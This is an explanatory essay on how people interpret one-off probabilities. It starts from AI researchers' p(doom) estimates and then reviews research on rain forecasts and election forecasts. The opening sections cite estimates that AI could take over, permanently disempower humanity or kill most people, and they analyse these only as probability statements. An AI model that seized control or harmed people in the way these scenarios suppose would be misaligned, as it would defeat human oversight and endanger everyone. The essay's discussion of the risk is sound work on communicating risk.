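# How the Public Understands the Probability of a One-Off Event: Reference Classes and p(doom)

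## What a p(doom) figure says and leaves unsaid

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where p(X) means the probability of X. Rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning and AI risk, used the term from about 2009. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. The figure that reached by far the largest audience came in September 2026.

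On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied the same evening. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced his reply. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one.

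Coxon's post had passed 110 million views when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) appeared the next day, and 150 million when Fortune (2026) covered it a day later. Those counts are for Coxon's post, not Hubinger's reply, but Axios judged that the reply had made the warning vastly more explosive. Estimates as large as Hubinger's were not new. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning neural network pioneer, had already put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a survey of several thousand AI researchers in which roughly 40 percent put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent.

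### The parts of Hubinger's sentence

Hubinger says "we" believe that AI could kill all humans, but he gives the estimate of more than 10 percent as what "I personally" think. He attaches no probability to the shared belief. The belief and the estimate are easy to confuse. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* applied the ten-year span to the company's belief, although Hubinger had applied it only to his own estimate.

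Hubinger's statement "I personally think it is >10%" leaves unclear which event "it" refers to. Hubinger may have meant a more than 10 percent chance that AI *will* kill everyone, or that AI *could*, in the sense of having the means. CBS News kept the "could" in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), but McGreevy (2026) dropped it in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

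The difference can be large. Let C stand for AI gaining the means to kill everyone by 2036, and K for AI doing so. K cannot happen without C, so

P(K) = P(C) × P(K given C).

If P(C) is 10 percent and an AI with the means to kill all humans has a 20 percent chance of using them, P(K) is only 2 percent. Hubinger almost certainly meant K. He had just asserted without qualification that AI could kill all humans, so it would be odd for him to give that same claim a probability of little more than one in ten in the next sentence. In everyday English, "could" marks uncertainty, and the percentage quantifies it. But a reader who saw only the headline could not compare the two sentences.

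"More than 10 percent" gives only a minimum, so it is consistent with both 12 percent and 60 percent. Most listeners would probably guess that someone who believed 60 percent would have written 60, but that guess relies on how people usually talk rather than on the stated figure.

Hubinger did specify a time span, the decade to September 2036, but many speakers do not, and figures for different spans are not directly comparable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a mean risk of 14.4 percent within 100 years. If the risk r were the same in every decade, humanity would get through ten decades with probability (1 − r)¹⁰, and setting this equal to 0.856 gives an r of about 1.5 percent. Hubinger's minimum of 10 percent for a single decade is more than six times that, although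 the survey's 100-year figure is the larger number. The constant risk is only a simplifying assumption, and Hubinger evidently does not share it, since GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves.

Even people who endorsed one another that evening gave different time spans. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, about four years away, and Hubinger of the next ten years. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable AI systems, wrote of "the next few years". He also wrote of "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which covers more than the death of all humans.

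### "Doom" covers several events

Marks's parenthesis points to the main ambiguity in p(doom) figures, which is what "doom" means. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Grey and Segerie give nearly the same list, with permanent disempowerment in place of loss of control. The ambiguity reflects a distinction in the literature on large-scale risk. As Grey and Segerie use the terms, a catastrophic risk affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, while an existential risk is one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. "Doom" might therefore exclude a war that killed a billion people but include a future in which AI systems ran everything and nobody died.

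The following figures have all circulated as answers to roughly the same question. Axios reported the figures for Hinton and for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, without a time span for either. Paul Christiano is a former head of alignment at OpenAI.

| Speaker | Event | Time span | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | next decade | more than 10% |
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | none reported | 10–20% |
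| Amodei, 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 14.4% |
| Christiano, 2023 | humanity irreversibly spoils its future | ten years from building powerful AI | 46% |
| Christiano, 2023 | most humans die | ten years from building powerful AI | 20% |

Christiano's two rows are the most instructive because they come from one person at one time. He also gave 22 percent for a takeover by AI systems, and 11 percent for a takeover in which most humans die. Lists of p(doom) figures have room for only one number per person, and Grey and Segerie enter him at 46 percent. Someone who said "20 percent" and meant mass death would look far more optimistic than Christiano in such a list while agreeing with him exactly. Two people may also both say 10 percent when one means that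 everyone dies and the other means a comfortable future in which humans no longer decide anything, and they would probably want different things done about it. Christiano separated loss of control from death again in September 2026, when Axios quoted him as expecting humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment. If that happened, he wrote, "most people could die".

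His remark starts with an "if", and people often drop such conditions when they repeat a figure. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the things the term can refer to: the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200, or that we die shortly after AGI arrives, given that it does, or the same for superintelligence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is loosely AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Suppose one person is sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2036 and gives a 10 percent chance of extinction if it does. Another thinks its arrival only 20 percent likely but gives a 50 percent chance of extinction if it happens. Leaving aside other routes to extinction, both put the overall probability at 10 percent (1 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.5), though they disagree about how likely superintelligence is to arrive and how dangerous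 it would be.

If a p(doom) figure depends on a condition, such as the arrival of AGI, that condition needs a definition. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and defined AGI for all of them as systems that are better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field noted that answers in earlier surveys had shifted with the definition used.

Some disagreements about p(doom) remain however the event is defined. For example, Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99 percent and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at effectively zero. Clear wording helps readers see when a disagreement is real. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses of stated sizes. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people by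 2050 below 5 percent. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed a billion people by 2050, so the second event must be at least as probable as the first. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" for the first and the forecasters' "less than 5" for the second therefore cannot both be right. Readers can tell only because both estimates specify an event and a date.

### The missing class of cases

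Even if a reader settles all of this and takes Hubinger to mean that AI will kill every human by September 2036, a gap remains, and describing it requires a few terms.

"There is a 70 percent chance that Anna comes to dinner on Saturday" is a *single-event probability*, a number given for one occasion without reference to any others. A *relative frequency* is the share of cases in which something happens. If a commuter's train ran late on 12 of the past 60 working days, the relative frequency of lateness is 20 percent. The cases that make up the total, here the 60 working days, are the *reference class*, and a different class will usually give a different share. An insurer can place a 19-year-old driver among all drivers, among teenage drivers, or among teenage drivers in one town, and will find a different accident rate for each group.

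A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who has left home may have a credence of 0.9 that the front door is locked. The door is already either locked or unlocked, so the 0.9 reflects only how sure the person is. *Calibration* is the match between such numbers and the outcomes over many occasions. A quiz player who says she is 90 percent sure of each of 100 answers is well calibrated if about 90 of them are right, but nobody could judge her calibration from one answer.

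Hubinger's figure is a single-event probability, and his phrase "I personally think" shows that it is a credence. It is not a relative frequency, since there is no group of 100 comparable planets of which ten or more were lost. Gold (2026) points out in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one.

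Waiting for the outcome won't show whether the forecast was well calibrated, either. Harford recalls Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to tie the prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Hubinger's sentence does fairly well on the first two steps, but the third doesn't work. If the event happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. If it doesn't, survival will barely separate the forecasters. Someone who said 10 percent gave survival a 90 percent chance and someone who said 0.1 percent gave it 99.9 percent, so survival favors the second forecast by a ratio of only 1.11.

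### Three questions for the listener

A patient reading the leaflet in a packet of tablets might learn that 10 percent of patients in a trial had headaches. The patient then knows what may happen (a headache), what the 10 percent is a share of (patients in the trial) and where the figure comes from (a count). A bare p(doom) of 10 percent comes with none of this information, so the listener has to work out alone what outcome it refers to, what it is a percentage of and what it is based on.

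Hubinger's wording mostly answers the first question but leaves the second open. "Percent" means "per hundred", and a listener who wants to picture the hundred cases has to make them up. Very few experiments have shown lay people an extinction forecast to find out what cases they imagine. Most of the evidence on how people fill such gaps concerns rain, elections and medical risks, where a class of past cases does exist, though forecasters seldom mention it.

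The speakers are often blunt about the third question. Grey and Segerie note that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and that each estimate reflects one person's assessment of factors such as how fast AI will develop and how hard alignment will be. Scribner quotes Hinton telling CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", though his own guess was still 10 to 20 percent.

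## What people think a 30 percent chance of rain means

Most people encounter single-event probabilities in weather forecasts, such as "There is a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow." Since the 1970s, researchers have asked people what they think such sentences mean. They asked about rain, not extinction, so applying the answers to p(doom) is an inference. Rain is a useful test case because weather services have defined what the number means, which lets researchers count how many people get it wrong.

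### The official meaning

The US National Weather Service has included percentages in its public forecasts since 1965. Its *probability of precipitation* is the chance that a measurable amount of rain or snow will fall at a particular point within a stated period. According to the agency's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, measurable rain is at least 0.01 inch, and a forecast for "Tuesday" covers twelve daytime hours, with a separate forecast for Tuesday night. The chance also varies by place, and one map from the agency's Louisville office shows 20 percent in Bowling Green and 43 percent in Lexington for the same twelve hours.

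Forecasters arrive at the number by multiplying two others, according to the National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*:

P = C × A.

The chance of rain is C × A, where C is the forecaster's certainty that rain will form in the area or move into it, and A is the share of the area that the forecaster expects the rain to cover. A forecaster who is 80 percent sure of showers but expects them to reach only half the county gives a 40 percent chance of rain. So does a forecaster who is only 40 percent sure that rain will arrive but expects it to cover the whole county if it does. Residents have a 40 percent chance of rain at home either way, but the chance of rain *somewhere* in the county is 80 percent with the patchy showers and 40 percent with the widespread rain.

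Forecasters can also get a percentage by counting model runs. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, runs its computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If six of 24 runs produce more than 5 mm of rain at a location, the Met Office puts the chance of that much rain there at 25 percent.

Meteorologists check the calibration of these percentages against what happened on many days, so psychologists have usually treated a share of days as the correct interpretation. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn explained that a 20 percent chance of rain tomorrow means rain on 20 percent of days with exactly the same atmospheric conditions. Those days differ slightly from days with the same *forecast*, since patchy showers and an uncertain rain front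 can both lead to a 40 percent forecast. Survey designers have used both versions as the correct answer.

### Four ways to complete the percentage

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) calls three common interpretations "days", "time" and "region". Some interviewees offered a fourth, which later researchers added to their questionnaires as "forecasters".

| Reading | What the 30 percent is a share of | Could tomorrow be dry everywhere? |
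|---|---|---|
| Days | days like tomorrow, or days with this forecast | yes |
| Time | the hours of tomorrow | no |
| Region | the forecast area | no |
| Forecasters | meteorologists, 30 percent of whom expect rain | yes |

The time and region readings are deterministic, in that someone who holds either is sure it will rain and takes the percentage to mean how long or how widely. Juanchich and Sirota (2018), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, give the example of a 10 percent chance of rain over ten hours. On the time reading, it will definitely rain, for one hour. If the forecast covers 1,000 square kilometres, the region reading means it will definitely rain on 100 of them. Under the official meaning, rain is not certain, and a given place will stay dry on nine such days out of ten.

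If no rain falls after a 30 percent forecast, people who think it meant rain on 30 percent of such days will see the likelier result, while people who think it meant rain over 30 percent of the region will see a false alarm. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, suggest that such apparent failures may reduce trust in forecasts. Misreading a forecast could also cost money. Juanchich and Sirota imagine farmers who take a 20 percent chance to mean certain rain, put off the harvest and lose part of the crop.

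The region reading is an understandable mistake, because coverage is one of the two numbers that American forecasters multiply. When they are certain of showers, C equals 1 and P equals A, so a 30 percent chance does correspond to rain over 30 percent of the area. The mistake is to assume that C is always 1. Tom Frame, a meteorologist writing on a University of Reading blog, also notes that the chance of rain and the area covered can be closely related, particularly for showers.

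### Eugene, Oregon, 1979

By the late 1970s some American meteorologists wanted to drop the percentages from rain forecasts because surveys suggested that the public did not understand them. The surveys had not measured whether people understood forecasts in words any better. *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) tested this with a questionnaire for 79 residents of Eugene, most of them students who had answered an advertisement in the campus newspaper.

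One question asked respondents to choose among four meanings of a 30 percent chance of rain. Only 39 percent chose the official one, a 30 percent chance of rain at any particular point, such as the respondent's house, while 56 percent thought it meant a 30 percent chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area. Respondents did no better with a forecast that gave no number, "precipitation is likely today", which 28 percent took to refer to a particular point and 44 percent to somewhere in the area.

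Other questions tested whether respondents understood the numbers. An easy one asked what an 80 percent forecast meant, and 90 percent of respondents recognised it as an 80 percent chance of rain or, in another version of the questionnaire, a 20 percent chance of no rain. For a 20 percent forecast, 65 percent picked the right odds, 8 to 2 against rain. Another 21 percent said that it would rain on exactly 2 out of 10 such occasions, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly". Murphy and colleagues concluded that people understood the probability but misunderstood the event it referred to.

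They acknowledged that their sample did not represent the public. In trial runs in four other American towns, 51 percent of 236 people had chosen the particular point and 43 percent the area, so even the size of the problem was uncertain. The problem was also milder than the one later surveys reported. Someone who thinks that 30 percent is the chance of rain anywhere in the county still expects that the county will probably stay dry. The only option that made rain certain was rain for 30 percent of the period, and according to Gigerenzer and colleagues, only 3 percent of the Eugene respondents chose it.

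### New York and four European cities

In the autumn of 2002 Gigerenzer and colleagues surveyed 750 people in public places in five cities, chosen because their residents had seen very different amounts of probability forecasting. New York's media had reported rain percentages since 1965, Amsterdam's since 1975 and Berlin's since the late 1980s. People in Milan could find them only on the internet, and in Athens the mass media did not report them. The researchers asked everyone to imagine a forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow, and to pick the most and the least appropriate of the days, time and region readings.

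About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose days and a quarter chose time. In each of the European cities, only a fifth to a third chose days, and time was the most common choice. Days was also the answer that people in all four of those cities most often called the least appropriate, so the Europeans had not simply overlooked the correct answer. One Milanese said, "A percentage of days is most absurd."

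People seemed to learn little from long exposure to percentages. The share choosing days did not rise steadily with the number of years a country had used percentages in its forecasts, and only New York fitted that pattern. People with longer experience of such forecasts were more likely to choose days, but the correlation was only 0.2, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in answers.

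The researchers partly blamed the weather services. The Dutch meteorological institute explained on its website that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain, next to a table in which 10 to 30 percent meant rain "almost nowhere" and 30 to 70 percent meant rain "in some places". An official at the institute admitted that even meteorologists gave conflicting answers when colleagues asked them what the percentages meant. A Berlin newspaper printed the chance of rain on a dial every day and never explained it.

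Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked people to explain the forecast in their own words. Many just restated it, for example as a 3 in 10 chance of rain. A young woman in Amsterdam thought the number meant the amount of rain, and a 74-year-old New Yorker compared the chance of rain to pornography, which you can recognise but not define. Others made up a class of cases. Several people in New York and Berlin said that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin pictured 100 clouds, 30 of them black, and a woman in Athens imagined 100 lives, with rain tomorrow in 30 of them. These made-up classes are the survey's best evidence that people will supply a reference class when nobody gives them one, because they were not chosen from options the researchers had written.

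Later surveys confirmed that many people choose a wrong answer, though not always the same one. In January 2017, Fleischhut and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany in person. Only 23 percent chose the correct answer, rain on 30 percent of the days for which this forecast is issued, while 47 percent chose the region reading, rain in 30 percent of the area. In Berlin 15 years earlier, the most common answer had been the time reading, rain for 30 percent of the day. Of 144 trained experts at the German weather service who were asked the same question, 77 percent answered correctly and 21 percent chose region, perhaps because forecasters think about coverage all the time.

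In Britain, Abraham, Bartlett and colleagues (2015) surveyed 274 people in and around Reading for *Do location-specific forecasts pose a new challenge for communicating uncertainty?* Only 27 percent chose days, the correct reading, though fewer still chose time or region. A large group answered "other", and many of them restated the forecast, which is not a misunderstanding. Among the 151 respondents who picked one of the three readings, 47 percent chose days. The share of people who understand the forecast is therefore about a quarter if all respondents are counted, or about half if only those 151 are. Respondents who were under 40 and had a degree did better. Those who got their forecasts from phones and websites did not do significantly better than those who relied on television, radio and newspapers.

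### An unclear event or a missing class?

Murphy and Gigerenzer agreed that people can handle the percentage itself, but they disagreed about what the forecast leaves out. Murphy thought it failed to describe the event properly, meaning where the rain has to fall for the forecast to come true, while Gigerenzer thought the missing piece was the reference class.

This stems from a disagreement about what a probability is. Murphy and Robert Winkler, one of his co-authors on the Eugene study, had written in 1971 that a probability of 3/10 means that the forecaster is indifferent between three dollars for sure and ten dollars if it rains. Such a number is a credence about tomorrow alone, and Murphy and Winkler expressly denied that it was about a large collection of similar situations. Gigerenzer and colleagues replied that meteorologists judge a forecaster's accuracy on a whole class of days.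 They also pointed out that the event in Murphy's correct answer, rain at one particular point, is itself singular, so an ordinary reader can't infer any class from it.

Murphy's diagnosis explains the deterministic readings better. If a forecast read, "There is a 30 percent chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall on your house between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. tomorrow," a reader could hardly take it to mean rain over 30 percent of the county or for 30 percent of the day, even though it mentions no class of days. Frame also sides with Murphy and cites the German survey in support, although Fleischhut and colleagues themselves recommend that weather services state the reference class.

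Although the forecast about the house defines the event, it would not correct someone who thinks that 30 percent of meteorologists expect rain, and it does not explain how to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Gigerenzer and colleagues would address both problems by adding that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it rains, and that at least a trace of rain follows 3 out of 10 such predictions.

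Explanations like this have reduced misunderstandings less than expected. Juanchich and Sirota report that earlier attempts to clarify the reference class, using different formats and explanations, brought slight improvements at best. One of the more promising ideas is to give the chance of no rain alongside the chance of rain. When Joslyn and colleagues tried this, about 64 percent of people answered correctly, but the group had only 33 people.

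Someone who states a p(doom) can make only Murphy's repair, since there are no past extinctions by AI to count.

### How much depends on the answers on offer

People who reject the answer "It will rain on 30 percent of the days like tomorrow" may have misunderstood the forecast, or they may just find it baffling to be told about many days when they asked about tomorrow.

In 2008 Morss, Demuth and Lazo published a survey of the US public that, as Juanchich and Sirota describe it, asked two multiple-choice questions about what a rain forecast means. The answers to one used percentages, and the correct choice was that it would rain on 60 percent of days like tomorrow. The answers to the other used the word "likely", and the correct choice was that it would likely rain at any one point. While 29 percent answered one question correctly and 19 percent the other, only 7 percent got both right. If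 the two answers had been unrelated, about 5.5 percent would have got both right (0.29 × 0.19). People who got one question right were therefore barely more likely than anyone else to get the other right, which makes it hard to believe that either question measured a settled understanding of the forecast.

Juanchich and Sirota then tested the wording directly by asking 92 Americans, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, to rate several interpretations of a 30 percent chance of rain. The respondents judged the days interpretation the least useful, the least correct and the hardest to understand and picture. About a third called it absolutely incomprehensible, and 44 percent said it was not at all easy to imagine. Respondents who found it harder also tended to rate it as less correct.

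For a second study, the researchers wrote a new correct answer based on how the Met Office uses its model runs. The answer was that rain would fall according to 30 percent "of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". Another 114 Americans chose between this, the time and region readings, and "other". Of these, 59 percent chose the new answer, 20 percent chose region and 10 percent chose time. Leaving out the "other" answers, 67 percent were correct, compared with 53 percent in an earlier sample of 339 people from the same website who saw the days wording.

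This comparison has weaknesses. The researchers compared new respondents with earlier ones instead of randomly assigning people to the two wordings. Some people may also have chosen the new wording for the wrong reason. In an earlier pilot study, 121 people read it and said what they thought the percentage was a share of. Sixty percent said simulations, but 29 percent said forecasters. The second study did not offer the forecasters reading as a separate answer, so anyone who believed that 30 percent of meteorologists expected rain could well have picked "30 percent of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts" and been counted as correct.

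Another question in that study avoided the problem by not asking for a class of cases. It asked which statement was absolutely true after a forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain in the respondent's state. Seventy-three percent chose the statement that it was not certain that it would rain at all. Another 17.5 percent thought that rain was certain and only the place was in doubt, and 7 percent thought that only the time was. This is the most direct measurement of the deterministic reading in any of these surveys, and it suggests that about a quarter of the respondents held it. They were younger and better educated than Americans in general, so the share among all Americans may be higher. Still, a quarter is far below what the German survey suggests, where the region reading alone accounted for 47 percent.

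Those 47 percent may not all have been sure of rain. The German respondents had to choose among three statements, and only the one about days left open whether it would rain. Some may have known that the day could stay dry and picked the region answer because it was easier to picture. No researcher in these studies asked a representative national sample directly whether rain was certain, so it is unclear how many of the German respondents believed what their answers implied.

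### Umbrellas and other decisions

If the misreadings were firm beliefs, they should affect what people do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked their 750 respondents at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella on an errand of about an hour. The average threshold was 55.9 percent for people with the days reading, 53.5 percent for those with the time reading and 50.6 percent for those with the region reading. This order makes sense, since people who think rain is certain should take an umbrella at a lower stated chance of rain, but the largest gap is only about five percentage points.

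Part of the reason may be that the region reading gives the right answer for an individual. Someone who is sure rain will fall on 30 percent of the county, but has no idea where, should put the chance of rain at home at 30 percent, which is what the forecaster meant. The time reading works nearly as well for a short errand, because someone who expects rain for 30 percent of the day will expect a roughly 30 percent chance of rain at any given moment. The mistake matters more to someone who needs the whole county, or the whole day, to stay dry.

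Respondents in the Reading survey also had to pick the best time for an outdoor activity from forecasts of the chance and intensity of rain. Abraham and colleagues judged that respondents generally made appropriate decisions despite their trouble with the definition.

Reviews of the wider research are even more optimistic. Mylne and Roberts (2024), in *"People don't understand probabilities" – or do they?*, a review from the Met Office, conclude that people do understand probabilities and make better decisions with them if forecasters present the information appropriately. The systematic review *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* reaches much the same conclusion, with the same condition. In 2026 Ken Mylne repeated the argument in a peer-reviewed journal, and the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* said that public understanding should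 not be a barrier to probability forecasts. The Met Office has an interest in this conclusion because it is moving to forecasts based entirely on multiple model runs and would like to publish more percentages. But the independent evidence about umbrellas and outdoor activities supports the same conclusion.

The reviews and the surveys disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different tests of understanding. The reviewers mostly ask whether people choose better with a percentage than without one. The survey researchers ask whether people can identify what the percentage is a share of. A person can use a percentage to choose better without knowing what it is a share of.

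Leaving out the percentage would not help people judge the uncertainty either. Fleischhut and colleagues asked their German respondents to imagine ten summer days on which the forecast simply predicted a thunderstorm for the next afternoon, and to estimate how many times no storm would come. The typical answer was four, and the weather service's own experts typically said five, but the correct answer was eight.

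The rain studies support fairly limited conclusions. Many people cannot say what 30 percent is a share of, the number who appear to get it wrong depends heavily on the answers they can choose from, and the misunderstanding has little effect on everyday decisions. People may also manage well because they get so much practice. American adults see almost four weather forecasts a day on average, according to a survey that Juanchich and Sirota cite, and they soon find out whether it rained. They can therefore learn what usually follows a forecast of 30 percent without ever hearing a definition.

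## When a probability is taken for an amount

Someone who thinks a 30 percent chance of rain means it will rain for 30 percent of the day has mistaken a probability for an amount. Patients and voters make similar mistakes with other percentages.

### A psychiatrist and his patients

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients he prescribed Prozac, an antidepressant, that they had a 30 to 50 percent chance of developing a sexual problem, such as impotence or loss of interest in sex. Many of them became anxious. Later he told patients instead that, of every ten people he prescribed Prozac to, three to five had sexual problems. This seemed to put them more at ease, and he realized he had never asked what patients thought the percentage meant. Many had assumed that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters.

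The psychiatrist meant the percentage of his patients who would have trouble, so at least half of them could expect none. The patients thought they were certain to have trouble and took the percentage to be how often it would happen.

This is an anecdote. Nobody counted the patients who misunderstood, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether the new wording calmed them. But it illustrates how such a misunderstanding can last for years, since the doctor and his patients agreed on the number and so had no reason to discuss what it meant.

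### Chances of winning and shares of the vote

Elections provide better evidence. Forecasters publish both a candidate's expected share of the vote and the candidate's probability of winning, and it is easy to confuse the two because both are percentages. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the two are related by

P(win) = Φ((m − 50) / s),

where m is the expected vote share in percent, s is the standard deviation (a measure of how far the result is likely to stray from m), and Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below a given point. A candidate with an expected 55 percent of the vote has an 84 percent chance of winning if s is 5 points, but only a 69 percent chance if s is 10. A reader who knows only one of the two percentages can't work out the other without s, which forecasters seldom publish.

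In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 members of an American survey panel a forecast for an imaginary Senate race that included a candidate who shared most of their views. One group saw this candidate's expected vote share, which varied from 45 to 55 percent. Another saw the equivalent probability of winning, which varied from 13 to 87 percent, and a third saw both. Everyone then estimated the candidate's vote share and chance of winning.

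In this race, 55 percent of the vote was equivalent to an 87 percent chance of winning. People who read the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote on average, while those who read the chance of winning expected 64.6 percent, which would be a landslide. Across all the forecasts, people who saw probabilities were 7 percent more certain about who would win than people who saw vote shares.

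Few respondents gave the probability itself as the vote share. Among those who saw only a probability, 8.6 percent gave a vote share within one point of it. If that proportion also held for the 87 percent forecast, and everyone else had answered like the people who saw vote shares, the average estimate would have been about 59 percent (0.086 × 87 + 0.914 × 56.5), only about a third of the way from 56.5 to 64.6. Most of the exaggeration therefore came from people who did not copy the 87 percent but still took it as a sign of a big lead.

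More alarmingly, 38 percent of respondents gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning, though 17 percent answered 50 to both, which is consistent because a candidate who expects half the vote has an even chance. Respondents who had just read that the candidate had an 87 percent chance of winning put it at about 70 percent on average, while also exaggerating the margin.

Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, found the same pattern with real forecasts. Before the 2016 US presidential election, they showed 1,244 Americans either Hillary Clinton's chance of winning or her expected vote share, both from the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, and asked them to guess the other. People who saw her chance of winning, which averaged about 75 percent, guessed that her expected vote share was 60.6 percent, when the forecast was 52.5 percent. People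 who saw her expected vote share made the opposite mistake, guessing that her chance of winning was 59 percent when the forecast was 74 percent.

To rule out the possibility that these people just knew too little about elections or distrusted the website's calculations, the researchers gave 197 people a problem with an exact answer. A jar held 99 marbles, some red and some green, and a statistician had estimated the mix from 20 random draws. If 13 of the 20 were red, the chance that most of the marbles in the jar were red was 91 percent, but the expected number of red marbles was only 63. Participants saw either the chance or the expected margin between the colours, and earned more money the more accurately they estimated the other. They still overestimated the margin when they saw the chance, and underestimated the chance when they saw the margin.

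### The French presidential election of 2022

In a later preregistered experiment, *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,934 people in France in early April 2022, days before an election. Some respondents saw The Economist's real forecast, presented as projected vote shares, as each candidate's probability of reaching the second round, as a description of that probability in words, or as a combination of these. Others saw no forecast. All respondents then estimated the candidates' vote shares in the first round.

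French respondents tended to overestimate vote shares. Seeing projected vote shares lowered their expectations for Emmanuel Macron by almost five points, which brought them closer to the truth. Seeing only probabilities raised expectations by about the same amount, so those respondents were less accurate than people who saw no forecast. The pattern was similar but weaker for Marine Le Pen, and the forecasts mostly had no clear effect for the other candidates.

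The probabilities also widened the range of results that respondents thought possible for Macron and Le Pen. This is consistent with the American finding that probabilities make people more certain, because the two studies measured different things. A voter can become more certain that Macron will reach the second round while becoming less certain how many votes he will get.

Respondents who saw both vote shares and probabilities did best at naming the two candidates who would reach the second round, and their vote-share estimates were about as good as those of people who saw no forecast. Someone who gives a p(doom) could likewise state both how many people would die and how likely that is. It is uncertain whether this would work, and Barnfield and colleagues warn that the effects may differ outside elections.

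### Did the percentages keep voters at home?

After losing in 2016, Clinton said she didn't know how many people had thought the election was "in the bag" because they kept hearing that she had an 88 percent chance of winning. Westwood and colleagues used a game to test whether such forecasts discourage voting. Each of 1,171 players belonged to a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Compared with even odds, a forecast of a 70 percent chance of winning lowered the share of players who voted by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90 percent chance lowered it by 6.9 points. Projected vote shares had no detectable effect.

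The researchers argued that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who builds election forecasts for The Economist, accepted that probabilities lead people to exaggerate the margin but was unsure about turnout. He is generally sceptical of claims that a small change in information has a large effect on behaviour, and many other things influence whether people vote. But he did not rule the effect out, since even a small one could decide a close race.

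Other experiments haven't settled the matter. Urminsky and colleagues found no significant effect on people's intention to vote, but with only 226 participants they could easily have missed a small one. *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players became *more* likely to vote as their candidate's chances improved, probably because of the rules. Compared with abstaining, voting gained a player one point if their candidate won and lost them one point if the candidate lost, so a vote was in effect a bet on the candidate. The evidence that people misjudge the margin is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this keeps them from voting.

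### The wrong side of 50 percent

On the last day of the 2016 campaign, FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 71 percent chance of winning. When Donald Trump won, many people concluded the forecast had been wrong. Dan Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Philip Tetlock, calls this the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" in *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*. People who commit it take any probability above 50 percent as a prediction that the event will happen, and any below 50 percent as a prediction that it won't.

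Events with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten, so Trump's victory did not prove FiveThirtyEight's 30 percent forecast wrong or right. *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?* (Gelman, 2024) notes that The New York Times had given Trump only a 15 percent chance. FiveThirtyEight's forecast looks better in hindsight, but the election was "just one roll of the dice". Gelman thinks we can dismiss the most overconfident forecasters, such as those who gave Clinton a 99 percent chance, but that it could take hundreds of years of elections to tell the reasonable ones apart.

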